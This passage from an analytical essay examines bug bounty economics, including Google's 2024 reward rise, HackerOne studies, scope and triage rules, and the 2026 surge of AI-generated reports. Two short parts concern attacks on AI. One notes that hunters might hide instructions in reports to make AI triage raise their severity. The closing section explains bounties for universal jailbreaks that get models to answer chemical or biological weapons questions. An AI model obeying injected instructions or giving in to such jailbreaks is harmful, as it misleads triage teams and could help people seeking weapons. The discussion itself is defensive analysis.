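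The published comparison's biggest limitation for the dispute about bounties is that it doesn't separate software with a bounty from software without one. It also doesn't compare AI with hunters. XBOW used AI to find its Chrome flaws while working as a hunter, whereas Mozilla's AI finds came from an internal team. If both count as AI discoveries, readers can't tell from the results which ones bounties would have missed.

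According to the analysis, attackers are known to have exploited only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. But they can exploit a useful flaw quickly. An AI agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, followed by five more within a week of disclosure.

### How much a surviving flaw proves

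A severe rating on an old flaw may exaggerate the danger it posed. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The worst flaw they found in OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. In the Linux kernel, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. Hardarson's Chrome flaw harmed somebody's security, but an attacker would generally have needed another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox.

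This defence of bounties is weakening as AI gets better at building attacks. Anthropic gave two of its models a set of flaws from Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to write working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test ran the engine without the browser's other defences. Still, a programme that undervalued a flaw because few people could exploit it may need to reassess it.

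The publicized flaws are also a biased sample. Carlini and colleagues chose their three main examples for being particularly interesting, and Mozilla called its choice of 12 reports somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic and XBOW both benefit commercially when their tools find something everyone else missed. A company that searches a program with AI and finds nothing severe has little reason to announce it.

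Anthropic also published a less selective result. It ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-level scale. The runs produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top level, where the model gained full control of the program. All ten were in fully patched software, but they amount to about one for every 700 entry points, a more modest result than the famous cases. A single run will miss flaws that repeated runs would find, and the projects didn't necessarily have bounties, so the figure can't be applied directly to a company's programme.

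Even an unbiased list of old flaws would not show how well a bounty had worked, because the same number could remain after a strong effort or a weak one. If a browser had contained 1,000 severe flaws 20 years ago, and hunters and the internal team had together found 15 per cent of those remaining each year, about 39 would still be there today. An AI tool that found all 39 would make headlines, although people had already removed 96 per cent of the original flaws. But about 39 would also remain if the browser had started with 109 flaws and people had found only 5 per cent a year, removing less than two-thirds of them.

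Other methods missed these flaws too. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer missed its flaw. Mozilla's internal team missed the two old Firefox flaws for as long as bounty hunters did. The critics' account of incentives can't explain this, because the team had full-time, salaried engineers who didn't need to earn bounties. The engineers and the hunters may both have lacked a tool that could examine every file equally thoroughly.

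A fair test of the bounty would compare Firefox with an otherwise identical browser that had never offered one, and no such browser exists. But Mozilla's records of what its AI models tried contain some evidence of what outside researchers had already achieved. In earlier years, several of them had reported ways to escape the browser's sandbox that all relied on the same weakness. Mozilla then changed the design so that this approach no longer worked. In 2026 its AI models tried the approach repeatedly, and the new design blocked every attempt.

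## Whether higher rewards bring deeper findings

If hunters leave deep flaws alone because the search doesn't pay, a company should receive more reports of such flaws when it pays more. In July 2024, Google made the first substantial change since 2013 to the rewards in its main programme, which made it possible to test this. Wang and colleagues, who all have positions at Google Research, used the company's private records to compare what hunters reported before and after the change.

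Google roughly tripled its top reward, from $31,337 to $101,010, and raised some smaller ones more steeply. A hunter who bypassed controls on highly sensitive personal data in an ordinary application could earn $31,337, up from $5,000. In the lowest-priority applications, Google left the rewards for server flaws unchanged and raised those for running code in a victim's browser from $100 to $200. For the deep flaw in the earlier invented example to pay as well per hour as the easy one, its reward would also have to roughly triple.

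### How the comparison works

The records run from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months under the old rewards and six under the new ones. They contain 957 distinct flaws from 487 hunters. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used two Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. Those two received reports of 367 flaws from 199 hunters. They left out flaws from special events and from grants to top hunters. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and other companies' reward increases would have made later results harder to interpret.

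The paper's simplest test compares the average number of flaws per month before and after Google raised its rewards, and estimates how likely such a large gap would be by chance. It can't separate the effect of the increase from the effects of anything else that differed between the two periods. If reports had been climbing by one a month since 2023, the later average would be higher even if Google had changed nothing.

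A regression discontinuity design accounts for such steady trends. Wang and colleagues fit one line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measure the gap between them in July. A sudden response would leave a gap that a steady climb would not. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly that month, and with so few months of data, it can easily miss a real effect. The researchers also tested whether the slope changed, since hunters who need months to find a flaw would produce a gradual rise rather than a jump.

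### More flaws in important targets

The monthly average for all flaws rose by 37 per cent, from 35.4 to 48.3, compared with 11 per cent in the two comparison programmes. A rise as large as 37 per cent would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). But the regression discontinuity estimate of the jump in July was 10.1 flaws, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8.0 to 28.2, and the change in slope was not significant either. The evidence that higher rewards caused the overall rise is therefore weak.

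The evidence is stronger for valuable flaws, which Wang and colleagues identified in three ways: flaws in Tier 0, the most important targets; flaws that Google's reviewers rated high or critical; and flaws in "high merit" reports, which the reviewers had marked as exceptional. Tier 0 flaws rose by 3.0 a month, and the regression discontinuity found a jump of 2.3 (p = 0.028), which is the closest the study comes to showing cause and effect. High-merit flaws rose by 3.2 a month, but their estimated jump of 4.0 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). Flaws rated high or critical rose the most, by about 5.4 a month, but their estimated jump could easily have been chance (p = 0.42).

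To see how strongly hunters responded to money, Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities from the average amount Google actually paid per flaw. High-merit flaws went from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, a rise of 211 per cent. The average payment for one went from $5,064 to $13,017, a rise of 157 per cent. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34, so each 10 per cent of extra pay went with about 13 per cent more high-merit flaws. The other results differ enormously:

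| | Flaws per month, before | Flaws per month, after | Rise in flaws | Rise in average pay | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 900% | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

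The approximate Tier 0 figures are estimated from the proportions and elasticity that Wang and colleagues give. By these estimates, hunters reported only about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. With numbers this small, a few more or fewer flaws would change the elasticity a lot. If hunters had reported 12 in the earlier period, it would be about 3.2.

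The formula also exaggerates the response when the starting level is close to zero, because it measures each change against that level. Economists often use the average of the starting and finishing levels instead. This lowers the elasticity for Tier 0 from 7.24 to about 2.1 and the one for high merit to about 1.2, and raises the one for high and critical severity to about 0.4. The order stays the same, but the differences are much smaller.

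A low elasticity makes each extra flaw expensive, because the company also pays the higher rate for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. Google's average monthly spending on high and critical flaws rose from about $23,000 to about $116,000. Even if the new rewards caused the whole increase in these flaws, each additional one cost about $17,000, more than twice the new average payment of $7,558. By this calculation, additional high-merit flaws cost about the same despite their higher elasticity, because Google paid more for each one.

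### Why tier and severity give different answers

Google's rewards depend on the target and not on the severity rating, so a hunter can earn more by finding the same kind of flaw in a more important target. If someone who used to find ways to read other people's records in ordinary applications starts finding them in Tier 0 applications, the Tier 0 count goes up, but the number of severe flaws found may not change.

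The records fit this explanation. Tier 0's share of all flaws rose by 6 percentage points and Tier 1's by 5, while the share from ordinary applications fell by 15. The mix of severity ratings changed much less. The share rated high rose by under 4 points and the share rated critical by 0.2, and either change could be due to chance. After correcting for the number of categories tested, the only statistically significant change in severity was in the share rated low, which rose from about 2 to about 5 per cent.

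Starting levels matter too. Hunters were already reporting nearly ten high or critical flaws a month, so three more would have been a rise of about 30 per cent, whereas the same three flaws multiplied the Tier 0 count by ten.

The average payment for a severe flaw also depends on which target it is found in. More of the severe flaws came from targets with higher rewards, so the average payment would have risen even under the old rewards, and this additional rise makes the calculated elasticity smaller. The comparison programmes show the risk of relying on average payments, because their average payment per flaw rose by 76 per cent even though their reward tables did not change.

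None of the three categories measures depth. High merit comes closest, because reviewers often use it for novel work, but the quality of the writing also counts, and hunters have more reason to write carefully when more money is at stake. Tier 0 reports also jumped almost at once, although Wang and colleagues say that high-value flaws can take months to find. Some of those flaws may therefore not have been very deep, or hunters may already have had leads that had not seemed worth following up. The study is good evidence that money can draw hunters to important targets, but much weaker evidence that it makes them search for longer.

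### Other possible causes

In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate bounty programme with similar rewards, and the publicity may have brought in more hunters. Wang and colleagues had combined the two programmes so that their data covered the same products throughout. When they removed every cloud flaw, 500 flaws from 266 hunters remained. The total no longer rose after July, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still increased significantly. A large grant in December may have held the total down, because it drew some of the best hunters away from their usual work and the researchers didn't count the flaws those hunters found under the grant.

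Google also reorganised its reward table in July 2024. The old table had a column for applications that would let an attacker take over a Google account, while the new one had a column for Tier 0 domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers became more willing to put a flaw in the top category after the change, the Tier 0 count would have risen even if hunters were finding the same kinds of flaws. The rise in high-merit flaws isn't measured using these categories, although it also depends on the reviewers' judgement.

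Flaws in Tier 3, the least important targets, also seem to have become more common, with the published proportions implying a rise from about six to about ten a month. Wang and colleagues say that rewards for this tier did not change, although the new table did offer more for flaws in some acquired companies' applications. Higher pay probably can't explain most of this rise, so publicity or some other cause may have increased reports across the whole programme. Such a cause would also explain part of the tenfold increase in Tier 0, but hardly all of it.

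Over the longer period, the total kept growing up to September 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that these flaws may have become harder to find after hunters reported so many in late 2024. In that case, the higher rewards led hunters to report a limited number of flaws sooner, without permanently increasing the rate of reports. This could still benefit a company, since attackers would have less time to find the same flaws. Other companies were also raising their rewards by then, so some hunters may have gone elsewhere.

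### Who responded

Hunters who had reported to the programme before July 2024 accounted for much of the increase in valuable flaws. Their contribution to Tier 0 and high-merit flaws grew significantly, although their share of all flaws did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new rewards redirected these hunters towards more valuable targets.

The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same in 2024, and most newcomers to Google's programmes never find a valid flaw. But a small group of those who joined after the reward increase found many more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. No single hunter accounted for the difference. None of this group had come from the other Google programmes in the study, so some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was at those companies' expense. Exploit brokers, who buy flaws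 to sell on, also compete for skilled hunters. They can pay orders of magnitude more than a bounty, but only for a narrow range of flaws.

Wang and colleagues explain these patterns by dividing hunters into two groups. Incidental hunters, the majority, come across flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more changes little. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. Wang and colleagues think the professionals among the veterans may have "always had the capacity to find such bugs", but lacked a good enough reason to look.

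The critics' account of incentives predicts this, and also suggests that a company with enough money can reduce the problem. Google's cloud programme, which offers similar rewards, paid over $3.5 million to 143 hunters in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. That is an average of about $24,500 each, enough to be a serious source of income for some of them.

### The lower estimate from HackerOne

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) had earlier estimated an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes that together received over 50,000 valid reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and the median bounty was $367.

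Sridhar and Ng used regression to predict the number of valid reports from a programme's average bounty, age, industry, size and other features. In their main results, doubling the average bounty was associated with about half an extra report a month, a small gain even for a programme that receives only four. They concluded that hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore benefit from a bounty programme without paying much.

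This result is consistent with Google's where the two studies measure the same thing. Google's elasticity for all flaws was 0.21, and its confidence interval includes the whole of Sridhar and Ng's range. Google's hunters responded strongly only in particular categories, which Sridhar and Ng could not examine because they had no reliable data on severity or scope.

They acknowledge that leaving out severity probably makes their estimate too low. Suppose a programme usually pays $400 each for four minor flaws a month, then one month pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and receives no other reports. Its average bounty has risen 25-fold while its reports have fallen by three-quarters. In a regression that omits severity, higher pay would appear to have discouraged hunters.

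Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A company may raise its bounties because its remaining flaws are hard to find and reports have slowed down. In that case, higher pay would coincide with fewer reports even if it persuaded hunters to search harder. Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables for the time companies took to fix flaws and for the number of new programmes, but not for the bounty. They reduced the problem by controlling for each programme's age and, in one version, for fixed differences between programmes. Google's increase is easier to interpret because it happened on a known date and applied to the same products before and after.

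The sums also differed greatly. Doubling a $367 bounty adds only $367, which will rarely pay for weeks of searching, whereas Google added almost $70,000 to its top reward. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that new hunters care least about price and the best hunters care most. This could explain both why a programme that depends on beginners would have a low elasticity and why Google's professionals had a higher one.

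A programme's age seems to matter more than its bounties for the number of valid reports it receives. On HackerOne, programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. By the same regression, a programme would have to multiply its average bounty by more than 40 to make up the difference. That increase is too far beyond ordinary price changes for the figure to serve as a forecast, but it does show that higher bounties brought few extra reports.

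Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes drew hunters away from existing ones, but Sridhar and Ng later found no significant effect on reports to existing programmes. Sridhar and Ng studied programmes that had started as private, and they suggest that private programmes keep a more stable group of hunters. If so, a company that raises its rewards may find it harder to attract hunters from private programmes than from public ones.

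### Rewards in 2026

Google has since started to base some rewards on depth. Its 2026 rules offer up to $1.5 million for an attack that takes lasting control of the Titan M2 security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the owner, and half as much if that control does not last. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, the programme focuses on kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. These are likely to be deep for hunters who rely on such tools.

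Google cut Chrome rewards in the same year, some of them to a tenth of their previous level, according to SecurityWeek. It partially reversed the cuts in October, mainly for complex memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). If Google published the monthly counts, researchers could use the cut and the rise that followed within months as a second test of how hunters respond to pay. They would have to allow for the rapid improvement of AI tools over the same months, a problem that Wang and colleagues largely avoided by ending their study period in 2024.

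OpenAI, by contrast, left its top reward for security flaws unchanged in November 2026 and raised the ordinary rewards below it. It had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The ordinary rewards are separate from what AI companies pay for jailbreaks. The midpoints of their ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical flaws can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for good reports and returning hunters.

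If OpenAI's hunters responded to higher pay for high and critical flaws as Google's did, a fourfold increase would bring in about 72 per cent more such flaws. That estimate is very rough, because OpenAI has different products and its hunters now have much better tools than Google's had in 2024. The bonuses for returning hunters may also work differently from a simple pay increase, since they give people who already know OpenAI's systems a reason to stay. Those hunters could find deeper flaws, or they could collect the bonuses for more flaws like the ones they already find.

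Two months earlier, on 1 September, OpenAI had paid far less, $6,500, for a serious find. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron combined two flaws to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees, then reached one of the company's internal code repositories. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and needed less than 72 hours to get that far, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (The Hacker News, 2026). They demonstrated their access by submitting a harmless code change, and stopped there. Hacktron says that OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report.

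The amount is less surprising given that OpenAI was paying for only one of the two flaws. That flaw was in OpenAI's own login system, and the other was in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's help forum. OpenAI said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the hunters spent under $3,000 on AI charges, which left at least $3,500 for the three of them. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November, it promised to top up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's had been awarded about a month too early to qualify.

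Hacktron's find was severe, but the short search suggests that it was not very deep, at least for skilled hunters with a strong AI model. The find also shows that a modest reward does not always keep such hunters away. Hacktron may have expected more money, or wanted the publicity of breaking into a famous AI company. It has looked for flaws in OpenAI's products more than once. Pedhapati's *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* describes a flaw in OpenAI's browser that let an attacker capture login tokens for any site. According to a notice now on Hacktron's website, OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. That work could easily be worth more to Hacktron than the bounty.

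## How scope, access and reporting rules change what is found

OpenAI paid for only one of the two flaws in Hacktron's attack because the other was in another company's software. Many programmes have similar limits. Laszka and colleagues read the rules of 111 public programmes on HackerOne in January 2016 and found that organisations typically excluded blogs, support sites and forums hosted by outside suppliers, either because they didn't control these sites or because they thought them low-risk. Attackers can still target excluded sites, and Hacktron got into OpenAI through a help forum.

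Hunters have little financial reason to search systems that are out of scope, so coverage there depends mostly on the internal team. Some exclusions are still worthwhile because they save triage time. Programmes often refused to pay for scripting flaws that people can only use against themselves, or for the lack of a maximum password length. Some refused reports of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, because they already knew their systems were vulnerable. However, such rules may discourage hunters from reporting minor flaws that an attacker could combine.

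A scope rule can also exclude one step of a serious attack. In 2026, the bounty platform Immunefi hosted a month-long contest on Firedancer, software for the computers that run the Solana cryptocurrency network. According to Immunefi's *Audit Comp*, hunters could enter only attacks that started from outside, not those that began after an intruder had taken over one of the program's isolated parts. A browser bounty with the same rule would pay nothing for the sandbox escapes that Mozilla found with AI.

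### Rules that go with more fixed flaws

Laszka and colleagues also used regression on 54 of the programmes to see which rules were associated with more fixed flaws. They controlled for each programme's age and average bounty, and for the popularity of the organisation's website, a rough guide to its complexity.

| Feature of the programme | Extra flaws fixed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules mention public disclosure of flaws | 60 | 24 |
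| Rules mention duplicates | 47 | 22 |
| Hunters can download the source code | 46 | 27 |
| Rules mention legal action | 23 | 27 |
| Hunters have a separate copy of the site to test | 1 | 41 |
| Hunters must use test accounts | 1 | 27 |
| Average bounty is $100 higher | 9 | 5 |

The result for disclosure was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the results for duplicates, source code and the average bounty were significant at the 10 per cent level. On these figures, mentioning disclosure was associated with as many extra fixes as an average bounty about $670 higher.

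Longer rules may not be what led to more fixed flaws, since a company that takes its programme seriously probably writes fuller rules and also answers hunters faster. When the researchers considered only the length of the rules, each additional 100 words was associated with 18 more fixed flaws. That fell to one once they included the other factors. With 11 factors and 54 programmes, a few unusual companies could also change the results a lot.

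The researchers recorded only whether a company mentioned disclosure or duplicates, so a company that banned hunters from publishing counted the same as one that encouraged them to. They also counted every fixed flaw equally, so a rule that brought in 50 trivial flaws would look as good as one that brought in 50 severe ones.

### Paying for duplicates

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a longer search carries a greater risk of going unpaid. One Firedancer contest instead paid for every report of the same flaw that arrived before the fix became public, according to Immunefi's *Boost*.

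Paying for duplicate reports in full may discourage deeper searches. In the earlier invented example, an easy flaw paid $15 an hour and a deep one $4.50. If the company paid for duplicates in full, the easy flaw would pay $25 an hour and the deep one only $5, because hunters duplicate easy flaws more often. To encourage long searches, the company would have to limit duplicate payments to severe flaws, and hunters might then share a find with friends so that each could claim the reward.

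Firedancer's standing bounty programme can reject a report as a duplicate only if it shows clear evidence that someone had already reported the flaw. Otherwise it must pay (Immunefi). In other programmes, hunters often have to take the company's word for what its internal team already knew. A hunter deciding whether to spend months on a search may value that protection, although nobody seems to have measured its effect.

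### Demanding proof

GitHub, which hosts software projects, tightened its rules in 2026. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, hunters now have to send a working demonstration of the attack, and a report is incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing how. GitHub welcomes AI tools as long as hunters check the results before submitting them. It also gives merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant security impact.

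Requiring proof should deter careless senders much more than patient hunters. Suppose the deep flaw in the invented example takes 400 hours to look for and another 40 to demonstrate. The hunter has a one-in-five chance of finding it and spends the extra 40 hours only if he does, so the requirement adds an average of eight hours to his work. His expected pay falls from $4.50 an hour to about $4.41. Someone who submits a model's unchecked output spends a few minutes on each report, and would have to do far more work to supply proof.

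Some severe flaws can be hard to prove. Mozilla rates some flaws found by its own staff as high-severity from crash symptoms alone, and it would turn away flaws like these from outsiders if it demanded a full exploit. As AI makes exploits easier to build, this demand will be easier for honest hunters to meet, but it will also stop fewer people who send reports in bulk.

### Invitations and contests

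A programme that admits only invited hunters gets fewer bad reports, and its hunters can learn the system well. But its hunters are less varied, and the occasional contributors it excludes may find rarer kinds of flaw, as they did on Wooyun.

Contests concentrate attention on a system for a limited time. On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a programme receives about 21 per cent of its first year's reports in the first four weeks, compared with 8 per cent if reports arrived at a steady rate. A contest can produce a similar rush for software that hunters have stopped looking at. However, the Firedancer contest ran only from 9 April to 9 May, so a hunter who needed 400 hours to find a flaw would have had to work more than 13 hours a day. The contest also divided a pool of money among participants (Immunefi), so no one could know in advance how much a particular flaw would earn.

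AI makes the time limit less of a problem, at least for people with a good starting point. XBOW built its Chrome attack in six days, after months of preparation.

Microsoft's Zero Day Quest offers higher bounties for a limited period, then invites a select group of researchers to a live event with the company's security teams. Nearly 100 researchers also took training, including sessions on server-side request forgery and on finding flaws in AI products (Microsoft, 2025). Training can help researchers reach parts of a system that outsiders rarely understand. It may also make their approaches more alike, which would reduce the benefit of having many researchers.

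### What triage costs

Elastic, a search software company, estimates in *Agents vs. agents* that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. If 400 reports arrive together and each takes 45 minutes, checking them all takes 300 hours. A team with a total of 30 hours a week for triage would need ten weeks, and the average report would wait five. If the team reads the reports in order of arrival, severe flaws wait as long as false alarms.

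A filter would shorten the wait but might discard something important. Suppose that 100 of the 400 reports are valid and 20 of those are severe. An automatic filter removes 90 per cent of the invalid reports but also 5 per cent of the valid ones, including one severe flaw:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to check | 400 | 125 |
| Time to check them all | 10 weeks | about 3 weeks |
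| Average wait | 5 weeks | about 1.6 weeks |
| Severe flaws that engineers see | 20 | 19 |
| Total wait for those severe flaws | 100 weeks | about 30 weeks |

The filter saves a total of about 70 weeks of waiting across the severe flaws. It therefore reduces the total time that severe flaws stay open if the company learns of the discarded flaw some other way within 70 weeks, and increases it if the flaw survives for longer. Some of the old flaws in Firefox and FFmpeg lasted more than 15 years. The hunter might appeal, but someone new to bounties may give up.

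Sorting reports is safer than discarding them, as long as analysts eventually read them all. HackerOne now assigns reports to its analysts partly by severity and by the hunter's record, according to Lee in *Navigating the AI Wave*. If reports keep arriving faster than analysts can read them, those at the back of the queue may never be read, and these could include a severe report from an unknown hunter.

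Elastic built an AI system that checks bug reports for about $2 each. It agreed with human engineers on 85 per cent of 764 reports whose outcomes were known. But if about 70 per cent of reports are invalid, which is roughly the share Elastic's system rejects at the first stage, even a program that rejected every report would agree with the engineers about 70 per cent of the time.

The kind of mistake the system makes matters more than the number. Elastic tested it on more than 3,300 old reports and found that it was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting and performed worst on access control flaws, which are among the most common on HackerOne. The system also requires stronger evidence for kinds of flaw that Elastic has rarely accepted. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could make it harder for the first hunter who finds a severe flaw of an unfamiliar kind to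 have the report accepted.

An engineer makes the final decision on every report that reaches Elastic's AI system. But the system receives only reports that HackerOne's own AI has passed, so a mistake by HackerOne's AI could keep a valid report from both the system and the engineer. Hunters might also hide instructions to the AI in a report, for example to raise its severity, so Elastic doesn't let its AI send messages or approve payments by itself.

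### The flood of reports in 2026

Even before language models, between 35 and 55 per cent of reports were invalid, depending on the platform, according to Laszka and colleagues. Lee, who runs triage at HackerOne, says a surge that began in February 2026, when more capable AI tools came out, has more than doubled the number of reports. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Checking them at 30 to 60 minutes each would take about 700 to 1,400 hours.

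AI isn't the only possible reason for a rise in reports. On Standoff Bug Bounty, a platform run by the security company Positive Technologies, the number of programmes more than doubled in 2025 and the number of registered hunters rose by 74 per cent to 32,000, according to the company's *Year in review at Standoff Bug Bounty*. Reports there would probably have increased even if nobody had used AI.

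Valid reports on HackerOne rose along with invalid ones. Better filtering can remove the invalid reports, but someone still has to fix the flaws described in the valid ones. Sources give different reasons for the suspension of the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software. Security Affairs blames an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, while the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* points to a widening gap between how fast people find flaws and how fast volunteers can fix them. If the second explanation is right, filtering out every invalid report would not have prevented the suspension.

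Lee says that the surge in reports affected public programmes more than private ones, and that programmes with open-source code in scope received even more reports. Several hunters were running AI tools on the same code and finding the same flaws, and someone still had to check each duplicate. Laszka and colleagues had earlier found that programmes offering source code fixed more flaws, but at that time people had to read the code themselves.

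### How programmes responded

Google tightened its open-source bounty in stages, according to Rudra's *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (2026). In March it began requiring stronger proof of memory flaws in its two most important groups of projects. Bug hunters had to reproduce the flaw with an existing test program from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, or point to a fix the project had already accepted. In April it stopped paying for flaws in the code of less important projects. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of code flaws in any of the projects.

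The March rule is easy to enforce, but it favours code that Google's fuzzing already reaches. A hunter who finds a flaw in code that no test program covers must get it fixed before claiming a reward, even though an outsider's report might add most there.

Google still pays up to $31,337 for flaws in how it builds and distributes the software, such as an exposed password that would let an attacker publish a fake version. Rudra doesn't say why Google treats these flaws differently, but engineers can probably check an exposed password much faster than a claim about a memory error. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google may also accept flaws that affect its cloud products through another programme. Hunters can instead earn $100 to $15,000 for writing a security patch, but only if it stays in the project for a month.

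Apple limited the number of open reports in August, raising concerns about delays to credible reports, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). A limit on each hunter makes people choose their best finds and barely affects someone with one severe flaw, but it works badly for the most productive searchers. Under a hypothetical limit of five open reports, at least nine of the 14 high-severity flaws that Anthropic found in Firefox in early 2026 would have had to wait. People who send junk can also get round a limit by opening more accounts.

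On 27 July GitHub divided its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one with higher rewards, which GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets out:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To be invited, a hunter must find one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity flaws. The higher rewards could make long searches worthwhile for invited hunters. At $30,000, searching for the deep flaw in the invented example would pay $13.50 an hour, close to the $15 for easy flaws. Newcomers don't yet get the higher rewards, so they have to make their first long search at the lower rate.

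The rules could also give a newcomer a reason to hold back a severe flaw. Suppose he has found one critical flaw and seven low ones, and GitHub invites people as soon as they qualify. If he reports the critical flaw first, he earns $10,000 for it and $7,000 for the rest. If he reports the low ones first, he earns $1,750 for them and at least $30,000 for the critical flaw. Waiting earns him almost twice as much, unless someone else reports the critical flaw first. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the higher rate for the report that earns the invitation.

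GitHub also limits hunters who lack a good record on HackerOne to four initial reports. On average, one in four reports on HackerOne is valid. If each report had that chance, about 32 per cent of these hunters would use up all four without a valid one. Careful hunters should do much better, but even they can't know whether someone has already reported the same flaw.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards in January, according to Sophos. The project still accepts reports through other channels, according to the Center for Internet Security. Ending payment removes the incentive to send junk reports, but it also deters hunters who need the money. Some hunters will continue for free, as they did for the unpaid programmes in the HackerOne data that Grossklags presented.

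A programme can discourage unchecked reports without removing the reward by charging for each submission. At least one cryptocurrency project now makes hunters pay a non-refundable fee in its currency to submit a report. If the fee is $20, someone who sends unchecked reports, each with a 1 per cent chance of earning $500, expects $5 from each and so loses $15 on average. A hunter with a 60 per cent chance of earning $10,000 expects $6,000, so the fee hardly matters. But it might put off someone who finds a flaw by accident, or someone who has no easy way to pay in the currency.

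### Filtering out noise without losing unknown hunters

The changes would treat a newcomer with one severe flaw very differently:

| Change | What the newcomer can do |
|---|---|
| Google's suspension | Look for an effect on another Google product, or write a patch |
| Apple's limit | Report the flaw, if the limit leaves room |
| GitHub's split | Report it for a quarter to a third of what an invited hunter would earn |
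| curl's end to payments | Report it for nothing |
| A charge for each report | Pay, then report it for the usual reward |

Requiring proof or a small fee seems least likely to lose this person's report, because whether he submits it would depend on his confidence in the flaw, not his record. Suspending a programme stops the most invalid reports, but it stops good ones too. Limits based on reputation fall in between. They would not have shut out the student Ezequiel Pereira, who needed only one report, but they could shut out beginners whose first few attempts fail, some of whom would improve.

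These judgements rest on reasoning about incentives and a few older studies. No published data yet compare the severe flaws reported before and after Google's suspension, Apple's limit or GitHub's split. Google has promised an update on its programme in the first quarter of 2027. A fall in total reports would reveal little about severe flaws, since any of these changes should cause one. GitHub could more usefully publish the number of critical flaws that first-time hunters reported in the year before the split and the year after.

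A company can also test its filter by having engineers fully check a random sample of the reports it rejected. Checking 60 of 300 rejected reports would take 45 hours. Finding no severe flaws in the sample would be reassuring but far from conclusive, because if the 300 contained 13 severe flaws, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that the sample missed them all.

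## Bounties for universal jailbreaks of language models

An AI company that paid for every jailbreak would probably receive many minor ones. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by paying mainly for universal jailbreaks. Each company sets a list of forbidden questions, usually about biological or chemical weapons, and pays the full bounty only for a single technique that gets the model to answer all of them. A technique that works on only one question earns little or nothing, so hunters have little reason to look for easy jailbreaks.

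### Why universality counts as severity

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind Anthropic's bounties. They worry most about people without scientific training who want a model's help to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need a jailbreak that works reliably. They also need detailed answers to most of the questions that come up in a long process, so a jailbreak that works for only one question in ten would not be enough.

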